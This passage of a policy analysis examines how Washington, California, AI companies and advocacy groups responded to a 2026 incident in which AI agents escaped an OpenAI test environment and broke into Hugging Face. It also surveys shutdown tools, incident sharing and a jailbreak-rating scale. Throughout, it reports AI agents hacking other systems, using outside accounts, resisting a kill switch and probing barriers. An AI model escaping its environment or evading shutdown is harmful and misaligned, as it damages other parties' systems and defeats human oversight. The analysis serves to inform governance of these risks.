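| 27 January | Full Senate | 31 | 7 |
| 1 July | Assembly committee | 11 | 2 |
| 13 August | Assembly committee | 11 | 3 |
| 30 August | Full Assembly | 67 | 6 |
| 30 August | Full Senate, on the amended bill | 39 | 0 |

By the end of August, none of SB 813's seven opponents in the Senate still opposed it. The attack may have persuaded some of them, but the Assembly had also amended the bill, which may have removed their objections. The committee vote three weeks after OpenAI's admission was no more favorable than the one before the attack. The bill had already passed the Senate easily in January and did not need the extra votes.

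The California Assembly's *SB 813* notes that technology trade associations had opposed the bill. The attack gave legislators a ready answer to them. AB 1405 also predates the attack. Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced it in February 2025, and a register of auditors was already central to it. The attack probably made both bills easier to defend, but there is little sign that it changed what they required.

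### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It is only 308 words long. The companies promised four layers of control:

- checks during training and use, including checks that models do not hack or enter other systems in unintended ways
- internal teams to confirm that the monitoring works
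- outside auditors to test both
- an independent committee of the board to review the audits and see that the company fixes any problems

No one can enforce these promises. Trump called the Accord "morally binding". David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader of OpenAI's safety team, said it was "no substitute for hard law", as quoted in the Associated Press' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation* (2026).

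The administration had chosen the voluntary approach before the attack. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order that called on developers to submit advanced models for voluntary review (Lau, Frame and Lennett, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). By 1 July the White House was in advanced talks with the companies about voluntary standards for new models, and by 27 July it had sent them a draft. The Accord continued this work in a shorter, more public form.

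The attack may still have influenced the wording. The promise about models entering other systems describes almost exactly what happened at Hugging Face, although by then it also described several other incidents. Amodei's essay or California's new laws could have influenced the part about outside auditors as much as the attack did. The ceremony took place four days after OpenAI paused training, which suggests that the White House wanted to respond to public alarm without supporting legislation. Earlier in September, Trump had dismissed warnings about AI safety as a "hoax".

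Trump also set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, with the FTC's chairman as one of its vice chairs. Clayton promised a report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by around the end of January 2027. The Force is also considering how existing liability laws apply to AI companies.

A less prominent document matches the attack most closely. On 16 October three federal bodies, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, published ten practices for handling incidents that occur while developers train or test advanced AI agents. The practices, which are also voluntary, advise developers to limit the agents' access to tools and networks and to keep monitoring systems out of the agents' reach. Most AI laws concentrate on products already in use, whereas this guidance covers training and testing.

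### Bills in Congress

On the day Hugging Face disclosed the break-in, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman was already calling for a US-led international forum to certify countries and companies. Members of Congress also had bills well advanced. Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill on testing advanced models and voluntarily reporting incidents on 21 July, the same day as OpenAI's admission, so he almost certainly didn't write it in response.

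Two days later Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of the most powerful systems would have to keep the ability to shut them down, and would have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. The department could order a slowdown or a shutdown, and a company that defied an emergency order could face a penalty of $20 million a day.

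The bill's date makes it look like the most direct response to the attack, but Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) questions whether it would cover such an incident. The bill applies only to systems that a company offers to others, and only to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", but the attack began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. To prevent another such attack, Lieu and Moran would need to change the bill's definitions.

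The FRONTIER Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July, seems more likely to cover such an attack. Developers would have to report incidents, undergo independent audits and regularly assess their models' safety. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, internal use or release of a model that presented "an imminent catastrophic risk". The attack on Hugging Face might not have met that standard, but the bill does not exclude models that are still being tested.

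The bill grew out of a draft that Obernolte and Trahan published on 4 June. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The draft would have overridden state rules on AI for three years. The July bill would instead stop states from adding new duties for developers on openness about risks, outside audits and incident reporting.

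Support for the bill grew somewhat after the attack. It had six sponsors in July, and by mid-November Obernolte had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The firm also lists bills that deal more directly with this kind of attack. One by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy and another by Trahan would let people sue over hacking by AI agents.

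Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that Senate negotiators were working in September on a draft that would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. It too would have overridden state laws. That month, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two other AI safety bills. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that the United States still had no comprehensive federal law on AI on 2 December.

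| Measure | Origin | Apparent effect of the attack | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Before the attack | None | Law |
| California SB 813 | McNerney, March 2025 | Perhaps easier final votes | Law, in effect from January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | Bauer-Kahan, February 2025 | None evident in its main provisions | Law |
| White House Accord | Voluntary approach from the order of June 2026 | Probably the promise on hacking, and more urgency | Signed, but nobody can enforce it |
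| AI Kill Switch Act | Lieu and Moran, July 2026 | More attention, but the text may not cover the attack | In committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Obernolte and Trahan, June 2026 draft | More attention and perhaps more co-sponsors | Under revision |
| Practices for incidents in training and testing | Three federal bodies, October 2026 | Probably the choice of subject | Published, voluntary |

In Signé's terms, the attack opened an agenda window in Washington but not a decision window. Congress took up the issue, but supporters of a law could not get one passed.

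### What kept Congress from acting

California and Congress reacted to the same attack, which did limited harm and had an admitted culprit, but only California passed laws. Neither the lack of deaths nor the arguments over blame can therefore have made legislation impossible. However, California's bills were already nearly finished, and SB 813 was voluntary for developers, whereas the bills in Congress would have imposed duties on some of the country's richest companies.

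The President's opposition was probably the largest obstacle. Trump promised in September that his administration would not "hinder or stifle" the industry, and the Accord gave Republicans an alternative to legislation. He never had to veto a comprehensive bill because none reached him. Congress was also divided over whether to override state AI laws, and the attack did nothing to settle that dispute. Many Democrats would accept federal rules only as a minimum that states could exceed. The administration had been trying for a year to override those laws without a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) recounts.

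The attack caused no deaths or wide economic loss, which made it easier for everyone to refuse to compromise. OpenAI found that its models had used accounts on four other services during the attack, but said it had seen no evidence of broader harm to those services. After the attacks of September 2001, senators with serious objections to the PATRIOT Act voted for it anyway. The Hugging Face attack put no comparable pressure on Republicans to defy the President or on Democrats to give up state laws.

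The proposed laws reserve their strongest powers for much greater harm. Lau and colleagues report that Anthropic circulated a draft bill in October that would let the government ask a court to block a model only if a disaster was foreseeable and imminent. The disaster would also have to threaten to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in losses, the same thresholds California uses to define a catastrophe. AI safety advocates criticised the draft as too weak, and Anthropic said it would reconsider the thresholds.

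Disputes over who was responsible, which held up the players in RAND's games, mattered least here because OpenAI admitted responsibility within five days. People disagreed about what the attack meant. J.B. Branch of the campaign group Public Citizen called it "a foreseeable governance failure". Keith Porcaro of Duke University's law school compared advanced AI to dynamite and nuclear waste, whose handlers must pay for any harm however careful they were. Tech Policy Press (2026) published both arguments within two weeks of OpenAI's admission.

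After the attack, OpenAI wrote that security teams needed capable models to find weaknesses before attackers did. Nvidia and its partners pointed out that Hugging Face had contained the attack with the help of a Chinese open-weight model, and used this to argue against restricting such models. Each side could fit the event to a view it already held, as in the debates after American school shootings.

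### The November elections

On 3 November the Democrats won both houses of Congress. They will have 56 seats to the Republicans' 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House, where a few races were still undecided at the start of December. In one exit poll, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

The poll is weak evidence about the attack because its question combined AI safety with data centres, which many people oppose because of their demand for electricity and water. Voters passed more than 40 local or state measures to restrict data centres. The poll also does not show how many of the 56 per cent had heard of Hugging Face.

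The result still changed the bills. On 19 November Trahan published an outline of a new FRONTIER Act that would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. The revision would also widen incident reporting and require audits when companies use AI systems to help build better ones. Lau, Frame and colleagues' *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) reports that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes and that Trahan might go ahead without him. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted the Kill Switch Act passed before the old Congress ended in January.

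Even with a Democratic majority, the main obstacle to a bill is the need for Republican votes. If every Democrat supported it, it would still need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster in the Senate, and about 31 in the House and 11 in the Senate to override a veto. Some incoming committee leaders were also lobbying against a special House panel on AI because it would take work away from their committees.

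The elections may have a quicker effect in the states. Democrats gained six governorships and now have full control of government in six more states. In the House, members of both parties formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to respond rapidly when an AI system fails by asking contacts in industry and the intelligence agencies what happened and advising Congress on what to do. The caucus has no legal powers, but Congress had no similar body in July.

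### The four factors

Chatham House's four factors explain much of this, but not all. Its account of framing fits well. People who saw the attack as a faulty test wanted better test environments, and got the October practices. Those who saw it as evidence that companies were losing control of their models wanted powers to stop them, but did not get those powers. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) describes the broader argument behind this disagreement, over whether it is safer to spread powerful AI widely or to contain it.

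Authority fits this case less well. No public body had an accepted duty to investigate, so OpenAI chose its own reviewers and set the limits of their work. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, which examined major hacks, would have been a suitable institution, but the government dissolved it in the middle of an investigation, as gabsherm notes in *The Pre-Positioning Problem*. The centre that tests AI models for the government lost its director in July after three months.

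Political authority was highly concentrated in the President, who used it to keep the response voluntary. Chatham House expects such concentration to speed up decisions, but in this case the President was blocking them.

Existing procedures mattered, much as Chatham House would predict. California's legislature had bills close to a final vote, the FTC had an open investigation, and the White House was already negotiating with the companies. All three produced something within three months. The federal bills had been written, but Congress had not agreed on how to bring them to a vote. International efforts had even less to build on, and the incident channel that the United States and China announced in September was not yet working two months later.

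The companies' interests did not favor binding limits either. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a petition for an international way to slow AI development if necessary, but any company that slowed down alone risked falling behind its competitors, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains. Elon Musk and Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis endorsed Amodei's essay without making similar commitments. Four subscribers to AI services then sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that they had broken antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown. A federal law could solve both problems by binding every company at once and making the coordination legal.

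The four factors do not include the scale of the harm or which party holds power. Chatham House also expects crises to lead to lasting rules more easily in fields with respected technical experts, such as cybersecurity. Cybersecurity experts analysed the Hugging Face attack within six weeks, but their findings did not change enough votes in Congress.

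## How AI companies and advocacy groups prepare to influence the rules

The attack on Hugging Face did too little damage to get Congress to pass a law. Some AI executives expect a much worse event and are preparing for the political reaction. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, published by the news site Axios on 9 October, Curi (2026) reported that leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately working out what would happen after a catastrophe.

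### What the companies rehearse

The executives think the most likely disaster is a large cyberattack that cuts off banking, internet access or even power and water. It could begin with AI agents escaping from a company's test environment, as they did in July, or with someone finding a harmful use for a model that is already available. Many people in the industry told Curi they expected a major event within six to twelve months. That forecast will be hard to check because it came without a probability or a definition of "major".

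A month before the elections, the planners assumed that Democrats would win Congress and move quickly to shut AI down. They expected a shutdown to be difficult because many legislators understand little about AI, a halt to data centre construction could hurt a fragile economy, and people have already downloaded many capable open-weight models. Democrats have since won both houses, but the new Congress does not meet until January.

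The exercises are meant to identify worst cases, but most of the effort goes into educating members of Congress. According to Curi, executives know that regulation cannot pass now and want to shape the laws politicians will turn to after the first catastrophe. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend much the same strategy to governments, most of which have done less to pursue it.

OpenAI replied that its teams prepare by working through a range of scenarios and do not treat any of them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

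Later coverage added more opinion than fact. Tom's Hardware considered such planning normal for a large company but not reassuring, because the White House lets AI companies police themselves. Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* quoted Greg Notch, a security executive, who called Amodei's related warning that a swarm of agents could take over the internet "far-fetched". Digital Trends' *AI companies expect a catastrophic AI incident* wrongly blamed rogue agents for breaches at two South Korean banks, when Curi had described a human hacker who used AI tools.

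RAND publishes reports on its crisis simulations, but the companies have not published the scenarios or findings from their exercises. Public information about the companies' exercises therefore comes from one article, which relies mostly on unnamed sources. Outsiders cannot tell how much time executives spend on limiting the harm and how much on lobbying.

### The advocates' checklists

Groups that campaign for stricter AI rules have begun to make similar plans. A memo that circulated among them in early 2026 advised every organisation to prepare for a "February 2020" moment, meaning the last weeks before COVID-19 took over politics. Each group would pick the one to three crises most likely to make AI the country's main political issue, write a list of specific tasks for each, and update the lists twice a year. It would then identify the preparation each task requires, such as getting to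 know a congressional committee's staff now if it plans to call them on the first day of a crisis.

The memo acknowledges that most groups will guess the wrong crisis, and that a group that acts on a false alarm could damage the credibility of the others. Some advocates said plans inspired by the memo helped them respond to the Hugging Face attack, but nobody has compared these advocates with groups that had no plan.

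Another proposal divides the work into the first 72 hours, the first week and the first month, because people tend to keep believing the first plausible explanation of a crisis. The following hypothetical plan is for a small American group that wants companies to report AI incidents. It begins when AI agents shut down water treatment plants in two cities.

| When | Tasks | What the group needs beforehand |
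|---|---|---|
| First 72 hours | Publish one page that separates known facts from guesses; call the staff of two committees; offer reporters an engineer to interview | Names, phone numbers and deputies; an engineer who has agreed to speak |
| First week | Send legislators a two-page bill; explain why a ban on releasing models would not stop accidents during testing | A bill that lawyers and water companies have checked; written answers to the likeliest bad proposals |
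| First month | Correct early claims that proved wrong; compare rival bills; contact groups in other countries | Someone to follow the investigation; a decision on which compromises the group would accept |

The bill is short because, gabsherm argues, a draft should be brief enough to start a negotiation. gabsherm adds that congressional staff should have seen the draft before they need it. For example, the Cyberspace Solarium Commission published more than 80 recommendations on cybersecurity in March 2020. Nine months later, the public learned of the SolarWinds hack, which gave intruders access to several US government agencies. A 2022 law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents drew heavily on the commission's recommendations.

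But Congress had created that commission, and some of the commissioners were serving legislators. gabsherm acknowledges that the laws in all the main examples came out of relationships within government, so they are weak evidence of what an outside group can achieve. Such groups also compete with more than 3,500 registered federal lobbyists who work on AI.

Some advocates think it is a mistake to put much hope in a crisis. *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* argues that people recognise a disaster as a warning only if they already understand what it would mean. On this view, the best preparation is to persuade people now, with existing evidence. The reaction to the Hugging Face attack supports this argument, because most people interpreted the attack to fit the view of AI they already held.

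Groups that fear an overreaction are preparing too. The Cato Institute's *The Emergency Need to Limit Emergency Powers* recommends that states restrict governors' powers before an AI emergency occurs. A governor would need objective, verifiable findings to declare one, so public anxiety or a company's unverified internal warning would not be enough. In 2021, Pennsylvania voters limited emergency declarations to 21 days unless the legislature approves an extension, but only after the governor had used the powers against COVID-19. Such limits would partly address the objection, drawn from the PATRIOT Act, that powers prepared for an emergency tend to outlast it.

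### Technical means that must exist beforehand

A government order to stop a company's model achieves little if nobody has built a way to stop it. Wilkinson and colleagues want companies and governments to prepare shutdown procedures, "circuit breakers" and ways of distributing repairs quickly. They also call for more investment in controls built into computer hardware.

| Means | Purpose | State in late 2026 |
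|---|---|---|
| Shutdown procedure | Stop a model and any agents it has started, on a named person's order | Companies can switch off services they host; the AI Kill Switch Act is in committee |
| Circuit breaker | Pause a system automatically when a measurement passes a limit | No agreed measurements or limits for AI |
| Preserved logs | Let investigators reconstruct what a system did and who instructed it | The EU will require at least six months of logs for high-risk systems when its postponed rules apply |
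| Emergency contacts | Get a warning to officials who can act on it | The US government is designing a reporting process |
| Emergency access for defenders | Give security teams the most capable models during a major attack | Companies have endorsed the idea |
| Chips that report their use | Show where chips are or how much computing they do | Optional software reports location; reporting on use is mostly at the research stage |

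Circuit breakers come from stock exchanges. American exchanges stop trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day. Everyone can see the index and agrees on its value, but nobody has settled what to measure in a group of AI agents. Setting the limit too low would also interrupt hospitals and banks that rely on the model. A shutdown plan therefore has to list the services that depend on a model and what each would use instead. The customers need plans too. Hengesbaugh (2026) observes in *Thought for the week* that few organisations have adapted their crisis plans to AI.

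Companies also have to test their kill switches. Tom's Hardware mentions a startup that paused its tests after one failed to stop an AI agent.

Keeping logs can conflict with privacy. In 2025 an American court ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that users had deleted, as evidence in a copyright case. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to those users. A narrower rule could require companies to keep only the records connected with an incident and to delete them after the investigation.

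Emergency contacts worked unevenly after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI notified the European authorities, but Californian officials said the attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. In October the White House's Super Intelligence Force said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. It then put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Department of War, in charge of designing a process, according to Hoefer's *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (2026). The demand came after Anthropic disclosed its agents' visa applications, which the company had itself reported to the government. Officials still depend largely on companies choosing to report incidents.

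OpenAI and Anthropic backed an open letter in August that called on frontier developers to open their most capable models to defenders responding to major cyber incidents, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). To provide this access within hours, a company would have to check in advance who the defenders are.

Chips that report their use could reveal large undeclared training runs, which would make limits on computing power easier to enforce. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, said in December 2025 that it had developed optional software that lets data centre operators check where their chips are. It opposes building kill switches into chips because hackers might take control of them. In summer 2025, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in chips it sold in China. Even if governments agreed on a design, chips without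 it would stay in use for years.

### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

A company that runs a model on its own servers can change or withdraw it for every user at once. If the company releases the weights, it can later stop offering downloads and updates, but it cannot delete existing copies, make anyone install a safer version or see how people use the model. A government could ban the weights in its own territory, but copies abroad would remain.

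In June 2026, researchers at the University of Toronto demonstrated that publicly available AI models could power a worm, a program that spreads between computers by itself. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, found this more concerning than the attack on Hugging Face. They want independent incident reporting that also covers open models and the agents people build with them. Reports from frontier developers would miss most such cases.

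Preparation for open-weight models therefore has to focus on testing them before release and, after release, on protecting the systems that someone might use them to attack. Banning these models would also take away a tool that Hugging Face's defenders used in July.

### An industry protocol after Christchurch

Social media companies have run their own emergency protocol since 2019. Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube founded the Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT) in 2017. Its members share hashes, digital fingerprints calculated from an image or video, so that one platform can recognise a file another has removed without receiving the file itself.

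On 15 March 2019, a gunman killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and livestreamed part of the attack on Facebook. In the first 24 hours, Facebook removed about 1.5 million copies of the video. It blocked 1.2 million of them during upload, so about 300,000 appeared at least briefly.

GIFCT turned its response into a standing procedure. According to GIFCT's *Content Incident Protocol*, an operating board of member companies decided whether to activate the procedure. Once it was active, members shared hashes of the attacker's video, kept each other informed and told the relevant governments that the material was circulating. Each activation also had a formal end. GIFCT's *Incident Response* lists three activations by mid-2022, after attacks in Halle, Germany; Glendale, Arizona; and Buffalo, New York.

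The results were mixed. In Buffalo, the streaming service Twitch cut off the gunman's broadcast within two minutes, but a copy on another site drew more than three million views before the site removed it. Nobody knows how much further the video would have spread without the protocol. GIFCT has since replaced the original procedure with several kinds of alert, including the Incident Advisory, which it designed for events where little is clear at first. An AI protocol would need something similar, because companies may not know for days whether an attack came from a person or an escaped agent.

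Critics objected more to the permanent database behind the emergency procedure than to the procedure itself. In July 2020 a group of civil society organisations sent GIFCT's new director a letter raising concerns about censorship outside the law, the growing use of the database and the secrecy around it (Human Rights Watch, 2020). Some organisations had already refused to join GIFCT's advisory committee, predicting in a letter published by APC, a network of internet rights groups, that their participation would be "window-dressing".

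The legal scholar evelyn douek called such arrangements "content cartels". The database held about 300,000 images and videos in 2020, and 72 per cent were in the vague category of glorifying terrorism. Outsiders could not check its contents, and people whose posts disappeared could not appeal. The digital rights group EFF feared that governments on the advisory committee would influence the definition of terrorist content in their own interest, away from public view.

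GIFCT responded by publishing an assessment of its effects on human rights in 2021 and, according to GIFCT (2022), adopting a human rights policy the next year. GIFCT's *Hash-Sharing Database Review* explains that an outside research centre later recommended ways to make the database more transparent and accurate, which GIFCT planned to carry out during 2025. By then the database was years old and many platforms relied on it. AI companies could avoid some of these problems by giving outsiders access to a shared system, and a way to challenge its decisions, from the beginning.

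### What the AI industry has now

The nearest equivalent for AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta joined later. In March 2025 its members signed an agreement to share information about threats, worrying capabilities and weaknesses in their models.

In November 2026 the Forum proposed a common scale for jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* explains that each jailbreak receives four scores from 0 to 3:

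- how much it lets an attacker do that existing tools do not
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how easy it is to use
- how easy it is to discover

The first score matters most and limits the final rating, which runs from low to critical. A jailbreak that only helps with attacks anyone can already buy online would get a low rating. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the scale before then. A shared scale would help companies agree on how urgent a warning is, but this one would not cover an agent that escapes without being jailbroken. As far as is publicly known, nobody at the Forum has the power that GIFCT's board has to declare an emergency and set off agreed steps.

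A second body, an exchange called SAFE, may fill part of the gap. An alliance of more than 120 organisations, led by Nvidia, proposed it in August so that companies could confidentially report AI security incidents and near misses. No single company would control its findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. Jacob Krell, a security researcher quoted there, expects the near misses to be the most useful, because companies never publish an agent's failed attempt to get past a barrier. He also points out that an agent's misbehaviour often leaves "no signature to match". AI companies would therefore have to describe a pattern of behaviour and hope that others recognised it, instead of searching for copies of one video as GIFCT's members could.

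### Expertise or capture?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains so much influence over its regulation that the rules serve the industry instead of the public. People who expect this to happen are likely to judge the companies' exercises differently from people who don't.

The case for involving the companies is that they have most of the relevant information. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a crisis response will suffer if governments do not know what the companies know about their models' abilities and failures. Legislators who write rules without engineers also make avoidable mistakes. For example, the AI Kill Switch Act leaves a gap for incidents during testing, which an engineer who tests agents would probably have noticed.

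Stoller (2026) argues in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules* that letting the builders of AI decide how to govern it is a greater near-term danger than the disasters they predict. If the companies are the only ones who can explain a crisis to frightened legislators, they can get their way without lying, by choosing which facts to stress and which remedies to call impractical. Their support for regulation may also be self-interested, since a large company can afford compliance costs that would ruin a small competitor.

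A proposal can reflect both expertise and self-interest. In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI asks governments to require developers, hosting companies, businesses and users to secure the systems they control. Many security specialists would agree, because attackers look for the weakest point. But the proposal would also spread responsibility across all these groups, and OpenAI makes it while discussing an attack that began in its own tests.

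The most useful evidence for telling the two apart would be drafts that companies publish before a crisis, when others have time to find the faults. Anthropic, for example, said it would reconsider the thresholds in its October draft bill after criticism. OpenAI has published its cybersecurity proposals and promised others on slowing AI development. If a company then gave legislators a weaker text in the week of a disaster, anyone could compare it with the published draft.

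Another test is to apply each draft to the company's own past incidents. For OpenAI, this means asking whether the draft would have required it to report the Hugging Face attack, and whether someone else would have decided which weeks the investigators could examine. A draft that would have changed nothing for the company that wrote it deserves suspicion. It also matters whether a company supports a rule now, while doing so could still hurt it, or only after public anger has made some rule unavoidable.

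The companies could also publish the findings of their exercises, including the embarrassing ones, after removing details that would help an attacker. So far they have not, which leaves the public with only their word, though it does not prove bad intentions. Advocacy groups should meet the same standard. MIRI's draft treaty is public, so critics can dispute every number in it, but many of the groups' crisis checklists are as private as the companies' exercises.
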